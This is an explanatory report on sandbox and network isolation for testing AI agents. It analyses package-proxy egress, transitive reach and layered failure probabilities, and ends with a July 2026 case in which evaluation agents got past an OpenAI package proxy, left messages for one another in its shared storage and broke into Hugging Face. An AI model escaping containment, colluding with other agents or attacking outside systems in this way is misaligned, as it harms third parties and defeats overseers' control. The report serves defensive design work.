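# Sandbox isolation and single-egress network design: why one permitted network path can be a single point of failure

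## How an isolated test environment for AI agents is built

Sandbox isolation means running a program in an environment, called a sandbox, that restricts which files, processes, credentials and network destinations the program can reach. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. Companies and institutes that test artificial intelligence now run AI agents in them, because agents write and execute commands that nobody has reviewed. Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is called egress, and a path by which it can leave is an egress route. A single-egress design has one such route, typically to a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages from public registries, stores copies and serves them to sandboxes. This design limits the number of openings, but isolation then depends heavily on the one that remains. In July 2026, a package proxy at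 OpenAI failed as a boundary during tests of the company's models.

A test environment has to give an agent a usable computer without giving it access to the outside world. An agent that cannot run code, read files or install software will fail at tasks for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Testers also have trouble predicting which tools a model will need during a long task, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in its August 2025 announcement, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The institute built its own tools because some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from files or the internet. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the July failure describes a research environment meant to give agents a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container in which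 the agent worked.

### What runs inside the sandbox, and what stays outside

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary program with defined inputs, such as one that writes a file or executes a shell command. A controlling program, the agent's runtime, sends the model a list of messages that begins with its instructions and the task. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the list and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a step limit.

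Only part of this loop needs to run inside the sandbox. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for evaluations, runs outside it and sends in the commands that the model requests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests frontier models, divides the work the same way in its evaluation software, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a trusted program outside the sandbox, called the runner, that makes every call to the model. The sandbox holds neither a key for the model nor the address of the gateway to it. An agent can therefore still work when its sandbox has no network connection.

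Evaluations and training runs both use these environments. An evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, on a set of tasks. For example, ExploitGym, which OpenAI was running in July 2026, measures whether a model can discover and exploit security vulnerabilities. A training run changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, an agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI supplied containers for evaluations and training from a single service, with network settings that varied by dataset and workload.

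Researchers also use "sandbox" in a wider sense. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "AI sandbox" only for a whole bounded experiment, including the tools for monitoring it, intervening in it and keeping evidence. The paper describes a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method used for comparison, and a cyber range as a contained environment for practising attack and defence. In network design, "sandbox" has the narrower meaning used in systems security, a set of restrictions on what an untrusted program may reach.

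### The layers between a command and the internet

Several layers separate an agent's commands from the public internet, and engineers can strengthen one while leaving another weak. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host machine from the boundary between the sandbox and every other machine. The first protects the host, and the second keeps data from leaving the sandbox and protects outsiders from the agent. AISI's sandboxing protocol makes the same distinction and treats tooling as a further axis, since testers can also withhold a tool from the model altogether.

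The inner layers differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. Programs open files and start network connections by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel. METR's *Isolation Levels* warns that taking over a kernel gives code control of everything running on it. Isolation therefore depends heavily on whose kernel handles the agent's system calls.

The lightest layer restricts a single process. On Linux, a filter can block some system calls and allow the rest. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev) gives the illustration of a standard container, where such a filter reduces the available calls from roughly 340 to about 300. Each permitted call still runs on the kernel that the host and all its other programs use. The main advantage of this layer is speed. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines agent code with ordinary Linux features,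 with a target start-up time below 10 milliseconds. It argues that heavier machinery is out of proportion to a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds.

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs, and gives it a private view of the file system, the running processes and the network. The operating system can also cap its share of processor time and memory. But containers on one machine share the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, as Podala Narasimha (2026) warns in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. An intermediate option, gVisor, places a substitute kernel between the container and the host. The substitute runs as an ordinary program and handles the agent's system calls itself, which leaves much less of the real kernel exposed. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some build tools have compatibility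 problems.

A virtual machine goes further and imitates a complete computer, with its own kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with a minimal kernel and only a few imitation devices, so that it starts quickly. Firecracker, the software that *Tracekit Box* (2026) uses to give every job its own machine, boots a microVM in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Kata Containers wraps ordinary containers in microVMs, and Kubernetes' *Kata Containers Isolation* states that the host and guest then do not share a kernel. They still share the hardware and the virtual machine monitor, the program that creates and runs the guests. Code in the guest would have to get through that monitor to reach the host.

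Engineers broadly agree that a microVM isolates more strongly than a container. Prasakis cautions that other mechanisms that share a kernel are harder to rank, because their relative strength depends on the threat and the quality of the implementation. In METR's software, tasks at the standard level usually run in ordinary containers, while the strict level uses gVisor or a microVM. None of the stronger options passes a GPU through to the sandbox, so a task that needs one can run at the strict level only by special permission, and the part that uses the GPU then runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

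The host is the physical or rented machine that the sandboxes run on, which METR calls a node. It has its own memory and storage, but several sandboxes usually share it, and it shares a network with the other machines in its cluster. Kubernetes, which many organisations use to place containers on a cluster's machines, relies largely on network rules to separate sandboxes. METR's rules stop the containers for one sample, or attempt at a task, from reaching another sample's containers. The rules act on outgoing traffic at its source, and METR tells its users not to assume that anything else isolates the other programs in the cluster. A further policy bars sandboxes from the cluster's internal infrastructure and from the services that issue cloud credentials. All of METR's sandbox traffic to the internet leaves through one shared public address, so the whole installation looks like a single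 visitor to an outside website, and tracing a connection back to a particular sandbox requires the internal logs.

### How the network side works

Engineers who want tight control begin with default-deny egress, a policy that blocks every outgoing connection unless a rule permits it. By default, a METR sandbox can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers of its own sample. Commercial services often allow outgoing connections by default. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each one outbound internet access unless the customer switches it off.

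An allowlist builds on default-deny by listing the permitted destinations; everything else is refused. It is hard to write because people identify a destination by a name, such as "pypi.org", while network equipment delivers traffic to numeric addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. Outside services change their addresses, so rules that list only numbers go out of date. Podala Narasimha therefore calls for policies that work by name.

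Most default-deny networks make a standing exception for DNS because software needs to translate names into addresses. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, warns its customers that a default-deny policy must leave one range of platform addresses open, or name lookup stops working. Operators can also use DNS to control what a sandbox reaches. A demonstration from the Kubernetes project combines a DNS proxy with a policy for each sandbox's identity, so that one sandbox can copy code from GitHub and another cannot until an operator adds a second rule. In two of the microVM networks that METR offers, the host answers lookups for outside names with placeholder addresses, so the sandbox never receives the real ones.

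A firewall passes or drops traffic according to such rules, and a gateway is a machine that traffic must pass through to get from one network to another. Both let the sandbox's own connection continue to its destination. A proxy instead accepts the sandbox's connection, reads the request, and opens a second connection of its own to the outside, so it can judge the content of a request as well as its destination. By default, METR's egress proxy accepts only the web methods meant for reading from a named host. A special exception lets an agent copy a code repository from GitHub but not upload to it. METR adds that such a rule does not limit what data a permitted request can carry out of the sandbox.

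The security of a network policy also depends on where it is enforced. If the host enforces the policy, sandboxed code that takes over the host's kernel can change it. Since July, OpenAI has been moving high-risk code into sandboxes based on virtual machines and adding network controls in the cluster that are independent of those at the sandbox. Some research designs, including *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), move enforcement to a separate virtual machine.

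Two kinds of server inside the environment commonly handle the remaining network access. One is a web cache, which stores copies of web content and serves them to sandboxes. OpenAI's WebCache gave some workloads access to internet content under central controls. Whether a web cache counts as a route to the internet depends on its settings. A cache that serves only stored pages gives the sandbox old text, while one that fetches pages on request connects to outside machines at the agent's request. OpenAI now allows live fetching only case by case.

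The package proxy does the same for software. The name can be confusing because "proxy" can mean either a cache for a package repository or a device that relays web traffic across a firewall, according to the documentation of Apache Archiva, a retired package proxy. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* defines the first kind as a "caching proxy for a repository managed at a remote URL". JFrog makes Artifactory, the product that OpenAI used. Google Cloud sells an equivalent, which it says is meant to give customers more control over the outside code their software depends on.

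### One package installation, step by step

Suppose an agent's task needs *requests*, a common Python library, and the agent runs pip, Python's standard installer. By default, pip contacts PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The firewall would refuse that connection, so the operator has set pip's index address to the package proxy. With proxpi, a small open-source PyPI caching proxy, this takes one command-line option.

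1. The sandbox sends the proxy's name to the cluster's DNS server and receives an internal address.
2. The sandbox opens a connection to the proxy and requests the index page for *requests*. Under the rules in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, pip first puts the name into a standard form, so that variations in capitals and punctuation lead to the same page.
3. If the proxy has no recent copy of that page, the proxy opens a connection to PyPI and fetches it. The page lists the downloadable files for the package, usually with a hash for each, a short code computed from the file's contents. By default proxpi keeps an index page for 30 minutes.
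4. The proxy returns the page to the sandbox over the connection that the sandbox opened. Some proxies first rewrite the download links. BatleHub, for example, replaces links to PyPI's public file host with links to itself, so that the files also come through the proxy.
5. Pip selects a suitable file, and the sandbox requests it from the proxy. If the file is not in the cache, the proxy opens a connection to the public file host, downloads the file and stores it.
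6. The proxy sends the file to the sandbox. Pip computes the hash, compares it with the one on the index page, and installs the package.

When another sandbox needs the same file, the proxy serves the stored copy without making an outside connection. In either case, the sandbox does not connect to the internet itself. The firewall must let the proxy do so, which gives the proxy wider network access than any sandbox it serves. The proxy may also hold credentials that the sandboxes lack. According to JFrog's *Package and Repositories Use Cases*, Artifactory can authenticate itself to outside registries.

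### Why designers leave a route open

The most obvious reason to allow a network path is that modern programs rely on libraries that rely on further libraries, and testers who cannot foresee an agent's approach cannot install everything in advance. This need varies with the work. METR reports that most tasks run unchanged at its strict level, where a sandbox has no internet access unless the people running the evaluation grant it. For a fixed set of known tasks, then, a network path may often be convenient but not necessary. It is harder to do without in open-ended training, or in tests of how an agent copes with unfamiliar systems.

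A realistic test also requires some network access. Programmers install packages and consult documentation as they work, so a model that is not allowed to do either is doing a different job from the one its developers want to measure. Anyscale, whose Ray software runs large computing workloads, similarly distinguishes between an agent, which may need to call outside services or install packages, and a program that only grades untrusted code, which can stay isolated.

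A proxy also makes large operations more reliable. If thousands of sandboxes each download the same library from a public registry, they strain the registry, and every run depends on it being available. PyPI advises organisations that download many packages to consider using their own mirror or cache. OpenAI says it uses internal package mirrors to improve operational reliability and to reduce direct external access.

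A single mediated route also gives operators a natural place to log network activity. OpenAI's network controls were meant to address risks including poor visibility into what a model did on the network. METR's egress proxy logs the method, host, path and outcome of each request it forwards, although METR describes the log as best effort and warns that it can lose entries. The proxy can also add a credential to a permitted request, so that the agent can use an account without holding its key.

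Testers run cyber evaluations with some of the model's safeguards switched off. In public products, developers surround a model with classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without them to estimate the most that its models could do, and it says that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk answers in that evaluation as unsafe. With the classifiers on, the score would have reflected the classifiers as much as the model. AISI follows the same practice. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, a security industry news outlet, the institute said that in its own cyber testing it had "intentionally permitted internet access" and deliberately disabled the classifiers of the companies whose models it tested. This makes sense for measurement, but it removes a protection while testers are asking a model to attack computers, so they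 have to rely more on the sandbox and its network to contain the model.

### Four network arrangements

The choices above produce four broad arrangements. They differ in what the sandbox can contact and in which machine makes contact with the internet.

| Arrangement | What the sandbox can connect to | Machine that opens connections to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| No route | Nothing, or only its sibling containers | None |
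| One mediated route | One internal service, such as a package proxy | That service |
| Several routes | Two or more services, or some outside hosts directly | Each service, and the sandbox where a rule lets it through |
| Open internet | Any public host | The sandbox, usually through a shared gateway |

METR's strictest container setting blocks internet access, name lookups and traffic to sibling containers, and some of METR's microVMs have no network card. These restrictions apply to the agent's network traffic. The trusted program outside can still send commands in and read files out, because the testers could not score an attempt without that channel.

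When a sandbox has only one mediated route out, the length of that route's allowlist matters a good deal. Docker shows users how to limit a sandbox to package managers, with a policy that blocks every host except those of the JavaScript and Python registries. The ready-made list in Docker's *Policies* is far broader and also covers AI model providers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. A sandbox that can reach that many services has, in practice, close to open internet access, even if all its traffic passes through a single checkpoint.

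A workload in OpenAI's research environment might receive the package proxy, WebCache or both, giving it one or more network routes. Each added route gives engineers another server to secure and another set of rules to keep consistent with the rest. Another Docker policy permits open internet access but blocks private address ranges, so an agent can browse freely without reaching internal services.

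A sandbox's network rules do not always show what network access an agent has. Some model providers offer web search or code execution that runs on their own servers. An agent can use these tools even from a sandbox with no network card, because the request travels with the runner's call to the model, which the sandbox's rules do not govern. METR advises its users to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave it off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is specifically about such tools.

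## Why one permitted route concentrates risk: the argument from theory

There is a respectable case for giving a sandbox that needs software packages exactly one way to get them. It rests on computer security research from the early 1970s, when organisations were letting many people share one large machine. The main objection to relying on that one route comes from the same research.

### The case for a single route

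In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, so it commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that existing systems could not protect classified data under those conditions. The panel assumed a "malicious user" who is authorised to use the machine and can run his own programs, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping intruders out. An AI agent in a sandbox is in a similar position, since testers let it run code and cannot assume that all of the code will be harmless.

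The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permissions in the cells. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, invoked every time, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Any program allowed to bypass the check becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard.

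A single route makes it much easier to check all of a sandbox's traffic, because one check covers everything, whereas five routes need five checks that agree with one another. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper's opening section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, also applies the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which a designer can easily overlook, and says the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

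Fewer routes also leave less to inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that normal use does not reveal an unintended way in, because normal users do not look for one. Finding it requires reading the software line by line, which is practical only if the design is small. They also prefer rules that list what is permitted over rules that list what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which a user soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal. An allowlist with one entry applies this preference about as strictly as possible without cutting the sandbox off.

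One route is also easier to watch and to close. Operators can log all outside requests in one place and block them with one rule if they suspect trouble. Saltzer and Schroeder treated withdrawing access as a difficult problem. If the owner of a file lets a current user finish, the user may read what the owner now wants to protect, but cutting off access immediately may badly disrupt the user's work. Operators with a single route know where to cut off access, but they still have to decide when to do it.

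Having no route at all would be safer than having one. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) defined the confinement problem as how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. Total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program, would solve this. But Lampson considered that rule "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system is a call and can leak information.

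Designers therefore follow what Saltzer and Schroeder call the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and engineers can use it to decide where to put firewalls. For an agent that has to install packages, one connection to one package server seems to fit this principle. Singh and colleagues apply both least privilege and complete mediation to AI sandboxes to determine which accesses a boundary must control.

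### From destinations to transitive reach

The package proxy is a checkpoint, but it is also an ordinary program with its own flaws, credentials and network connections. An agent that takes control of the proxy can use those connections. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, the boundary failed at the package proxy.

Anderson described a similar weakness in GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read input or write output the program had to ask the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, to act for it. While acting for the program, the supervisor was "in effect an extension of that user", and most of it ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor was hard to trust as a checking mechanism in its own right, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,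 far too many to analyse completely, and several test teams had already broken through it.

A package proxy does for a sandbox roughly what that supervisor did for a user's program, since it opens outside connections on the sandbox's behalf with its own, wider permissions. If the firewall rules are right, all of the sandbox's outside traffic passes through the proxy, but it is much less certain that the proxy resists tampering or can be tested completely. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), a post by a company that sells software-development tools, describes the proxy in the July case as a service that authenticates callers, runs software with vulnerabilities and connects to the public internet. Such a service is considerably more complex than the small mechanism described in the 1972 study.

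Anderson did think that engineers could build a narrower service securely, even on the machines of the time. This was a query system, in which users submit queries but cannot write programs. The system would have to check every reference to its data and give users no other facilities. A package proxy that only answers requests for packages comes close to this. He thought the main remaining risk was a hidden entrance in the query software or in whatever lay underneath it. An accidental flaw in either place would do the same harm.

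Lampson called his rule for such helpers transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that is not trusted, the second program must be confined too. Trusting a program, in his sense, means believing that it will not leak the data or help any confined program that calls it to do so. A sandbox designer must therefore either confine each service on the allowlist as tightly as the agent or have good reason to trust it. A proxy with open internet access that nobody has examined closely meets neither condition. The 1973 note deals only with data leaks, but the rule also applies when an agent that controls a proxy sends commands to outside machines, because commands need an outgoing channel just as data does.

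On this view, the right measure of a network policy is its transitive reach, meaning everything a program could reach if it took control of the services it is allowed to contact. Saltzer and Schroeder apply this kind of reasoning to whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file. They check whether he has access to it, then whether he can change the list of people who have access, then whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

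For a network, the same exercise produces a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each machine or service is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can open a connection to B. A simple single-egress design might have these arrows:

- sandbox → package proxy
- package proxy → public package registry
- package proxy → all other hosts on the internet
- package proxy → internal storage and account database

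Only one arrow leaves the sandbox, so its allowlist has one entry, but its transitive reach includes the whole public internet and two internal systems. Credentials can also add arrows, because anyone who controls the proxy can use the keys it holds. If the operator removes the arrow from the proxy to all other internet hosts, the sandbox's transitive reach shrinks to a tiny fraction of its former size, even though its allowlist doesn't change.

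A sandbox with a shorter allowlist can be less safe than one with a longer list. For example, one sandbox might be able to contact ten file servers that cannot open outgoing connections, while another can contact only a proxy with full internet access. An agent that took over everything it could contact would gain ten file servers in the first sandbox and access to the whole internet in the second. The number of entries still matters because each server may have a flaw, so a longer list generally makes a compromise more likely. The harm that would follow depends roughly on transitive reach, which is everything the agent could contact directly or through other machines.

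GitLab attributes the oversight to people judging each allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it. This test is sensible for a build job that runs the same steps every day, but inadequate for an agent that can look for flaws in the services it contacts. In GitLab's view, operators should treat an internal service as internet-facing if untrusted code can reach it.

Transitive reach is hard to use as a measure because nearly everything online connects to nearly everything else. The registry has administrators and the administrators have laptops, so if the arrows are followed far enough, every networked sandbox can reach the whole world, and the measure can't distinguish one design from another. The transitivity rule suggests stopping at a program that is itself confined, or at one that the operator has good grounds to trust, with Anderson's three requirements as the standard for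 trust. It also helps to count how many separate programs an agent would have to take over on the easiest way out (one, in the graph above).

### Why extra routes do not help

Engineers usually back up a critical component with a second one. If one package proxy goes down, agents can fetch packages through the other. This works well against outages, because both proxies have to stop before the service does, but it does not work for containment, because an agent can get out if either proxy fails as a boundary.

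Suppose that a sandbox has several routes, and that route *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of failing as a boundary during a test, independently of the others. The chance that every route holds is the product of the separate chances (1 − *p*ᵢ). The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where ∏ stands for multiplication over all the routes. Any added route that can fail makes the result larger. With one route at 5% the chance is 5%, and with three such routes it is about 14%.

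When controls stand one behind another on the same route, the agent has to get through all of them, so their failure probabilities multiply if they fail independently. If two controls each have a 5% chance of failing to stop the agent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. Engineers call this arrangement "in series" and the side-by-side arrangement "in parallel". Controls in series make outages more likely if they fail closed, because work stops whenever any one of them is down.

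The illustrative table below assumes that each proxy or control has a 1% chance of an outage and a separate 1% chance of failing as a boundary, that all these events are independent, and that a control that is down blocks traffic.

| Arrangement | Chance that agents cannot get packages | Chance that an agent can get out |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 1% | 1% |
| Two proxies in parallel | 0.01% | 1.99% |
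| Two controls in series | 1.99% | 0.01% |

If agents can make only a fixed number of attempts and all the parallel routes are equally strong, dividing the attempts among more routes leaves the overall chance of success roughly unchanged. Extra routes increase the risk when one of them is weaker than the rest or when the agents have attempts to spare, and operators can seldom rule out either condition.

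The same formula covers ways out that are not network routes. An agent can try to break out of its container into the host machine, or it can try to misuse the proxy. It can send requests to the proxy from inside the container, so the two are in parallel, even though a diagram may show them as nested layers. If the container has a 0.1% chance of failing and the proxy a 5% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 5.1%. Replacing the container with a virtual machine that is one-tenth as likely to fail lowers the total to about 5.0%.

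Singh and colleagues propose a rule that leads to the same conclusion: a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. Under this rule, excellent test results for a virtual machine do little to show that the whole environment is contained if nobody has examined the proxy.

### A worked example, and what common causes do to it

The 1,200 attempts in this example roughly match the number of agents in the July 2026 case, but the success rate is invented and would be very hard to measure, for reasons Saltzer and Schroeder explain. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, so one can calculate how long guessing it will take. But most protections fail when somebody finds a mistake in the implementation, and reliable estimates of how long that search will take are "very difficult to make".

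If each attempt to breach a layer of protection has a 0.001 probability of success, independently of the others, the probability that 1,200 attempts all fail is 0.999<sup>1,200</sup>, or about 0.30. The layer therefore has about a 70% chance of being breached at least once, even though it stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts on average.

Suppose a second layer of the same strength sits behind the first, and a single attempt must get through both. If the layers are independent, the chance per attempt is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of 1,200 attempts succeeds is then about 0.12%.

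Nearly all of this improvement depends on the layers being independent. Safety engineers in the nuclear industry have long worried about this assumption, since a plant's back-up systems are of little use if one event disables them all. In lecture slides, Zio (2025) warns that dependent failures can defeat redundant barriers, and that an analysis that omits them will grossly underestimate the risk. He distinguishes common-cause failures, in which several components fail directly from one shared cause, from cascading failures, in which the loss of one component puts more load on the rest. His examples are the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant for the first and the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States for the second.

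Reliability engineers often represent common causes with one number, β, the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats the other layer too. The chance that an attempt gets through both layers is then

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Here β*p* is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that both layers fail separately on the same attempt. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the chance of a breach on each attempt is 0.0001 + 0.00000081. Over 1,200 attempts, the chance of a breach is about 11%, nearly a hundred times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause.

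| Layers | Chance per attempt | Chance over 1,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.001 | about 70% |
| Two layers, no common cause | 0.000001 | about 0.12% |
| Two layers, 1% of failures shared | 0.000011 | about 1.3% |
| Two layers, 10% of failures shared | 0.0001008 | about 11% |
| Two layers, all failures shared | 0.001 | about 70% |

A third layer with the same exposure to the common cause would barely change the 11% risk. Halving β would roughly halve it, as would making both layers twice as strong.

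In a sandbox network, common causes are often ordinary. Two proxies that run the same product have the same flaws. A proxy and a firewall may accept the same administrator's password, or an engineer may generate the rules for both from one configuration file that contains a mistake. Zio lists similar causes in industrial plants, including failure of shared hardware and human error in operation or maintenance.

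Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege calls for a mechanism that needs two keys to unlock it, like a safe-deposit box at a bank. If the keys are kept apart and different programs, organisations or individuals are responsible for them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Two network controls under one administrator account don't provide this benefit, because they are like two keys on the same ring.

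### Why real attempts are not independent

The example also assumes that the 1,200 attempts are independent, which is unrealistic for a group of agents. Some of the errors from these assumptions raise the estimate and others lower it.

Treating the attempts as independent overstates the danger for two reasons. First, all the agents face the same proxy, which either has a flaw they can find or does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has such a flaw, that each attempt then has a 1% chance of success, and that no attempt can succeed otherwise. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 attempts succeeds is about 10%, compared with 70% in the independent calculation. If the flaw does exist, about a dozen attempts succeed. Second, copies of one model are likely to try many of the same things, so 1,200 attempts may amount to far fewer different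 ones.

A proxy may still have flaws even if many attempts to get past it have failed. Anderson made the same argument about the teams that tested computers in his day by trying to break in. Their results depended heavily on the team's skill, so when a team failed, the most anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown. A proxy that has withstood one generation of models may likewise have flaws that a more capable generation will find.

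When agents share what they learn, each attempt's chance of success rises during a run. According to GitLab, the agents in the July case examined the proxy together and passed on a working method, so later attempts built on earlier ones. Even a failed attempt helps if the agent reports it, because the others can avoid repeating it. A fixed chance of 0.001 per attempt therefore describes only the start of a run.

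Sharing affects the two-layer calculation most. The 0.12% figure applies only if a single attempt must defeat both layers and everything resets before the next attempt. Suppose instead that the outer layer stays open to all agents once any of them gets through, and that each layer faces 1,200 attempts. Each layer then has a 70% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is about 49%. If the agents have only 1,200 attempts in total across the two layers, that chance is about 34%.

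In this version, the two layers are still just as independent, sharing no software, credentials or administrator, but the agents keep what they have gained. A second layer then adds much less protection unless the operators notice that the outer layer has failed and either stop the run or repair the damage while the inner layer still holds.

Detecting a break-in depends on records, and Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computer systems could rely on them. Breaking into a filing cabinet leaves it damaged, but a clever attacker on a computer can undo the damage and alter any record the system keeps internally. A log that exists only on the proxy is therefore poor evidence of whether the proxy has been compromised, which weakens one of the main arguments for a single route.

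### One route or one control

A single route does not have to be a single point of failure. Suppose traffic from the proxy must also pass through a firewall that lets the proxy contact only the package registry. If the firewall runs on a separate machine and different people administer it with different credentials, an agent that takes over the proxy still cannot connect to an arbitrary outside host. Several routes can also share a single point of failure. If a sandbox has three routes that all depend on one gateway to enforce their rules, anyone who controls the gateway can defeat containment on all three.

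The single point of failure comes from relying on a single control, rather than from having a single route. The two are easy to confuse in a typical package-proxy design because one program both provides the route and controls it. That program decides which requests to honour, makes the outside connections and often writes the log. Several checks inside it, such as a login and a list of permitted registries, count as one control here, because an agent that takes over the program can bypass them all at once.

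When all traffic takes one route, a failure in whatever controls that route can do more damage. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that many users share and all depend on. Every such mechanism could carry information between users, and it has to satisfy all of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two. A proxy that serves thousands of sandboxes is one such mechanism. Anderson similarly warned that because computers on a network tended to accept each other's messages as valid, a malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the entire network.

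It is easier to put several controls in series on one route than on five. The theory therefore favours keeping the single route and adding an independent control beyond the proxy. Even this would not achieve confinement in the strict sense. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel through which information might leave even a moderately complex system. Legitimate channels can leak information too. His example was the bill for a computing service, which the service's owner has to see. Even in a suitably restricted format, the bill could reveal a few bits or tens of bits about the customer's data. Programs can also leak data through what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on system load. He suggested limiting the capacity of these channels if blocking them completely would cost too much and the customer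 could accept some leakage.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may show that the violation is unimportant. For example, a proxy with no further control behind it might be acceptable for a weak model on harmless tasks. To check a design for single points of failure, a reviewer can assume that the agent controls each component in turn and see what would still block the agent's traffic. If nothing would, that component is a single point of failure, however many routes the sandbox has.

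## The July 2026 case: one package proxy as the only way out

OpenAI's research environment in early 2026 would have failed this check at its package proxy. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test got past the proxy's restrictions to reach the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

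OpenAI has given the fullest account of the architecture. Hugging Face, the victim, published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. A long technical timeline followed later that month. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results in August.

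### The routes and the shared credential

The package proxy was the main exit in this case, though short accounts usually describe it as the only one. The proxy was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself, and OpenAI says that flaws in it became the agents' "principal egress path". Hugging Face's timeline, in a passage reproduced in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, also describes the proxy as one of the main permitted ways out.

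The other route was WebCache, a service that only some workloads had. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used it to search the public web for a missing file, then tried to get the file from Hugging Face with an access token exposed online. Although WebCache was meant to supply web content under central controls, agents also used it on 26 May to write to Hugging Face, where they added a file to one repository, created another, and put a small application online. OpenAI says that this happened in an unrelated workload and that it has no evidence of a link to the July break-in.

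OpenAI's table of events also shows agents exchanging messages on a second instance of the package proxy, Artifactory, by 17 June. Both instances ran the same product, so an agent that had learned to misuse one could probably misuse the other.

Every training or evaluation run had its own container, but many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI had set this up deliberately so that agents could install packages. A server can't distinguish between runs that share a login, and Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from seeing one another's activity or communicating. Agents in separate containers were therefore all using a common store, even though they were supposed to know nothing of one another.

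### From a stray file to a break-in

The dates below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come mainly from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the proxy, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the proxy |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the proxy |
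| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but the run continues |
| 4–6 July | The proxy goes down, and OpenAI investigates and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face establish that they are investigating the same incident |

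The early episodes began with tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents in Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the documents through the proxy, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file put a note in the proxy's storage: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. The shared credential let them do this without exploiting any flaw.

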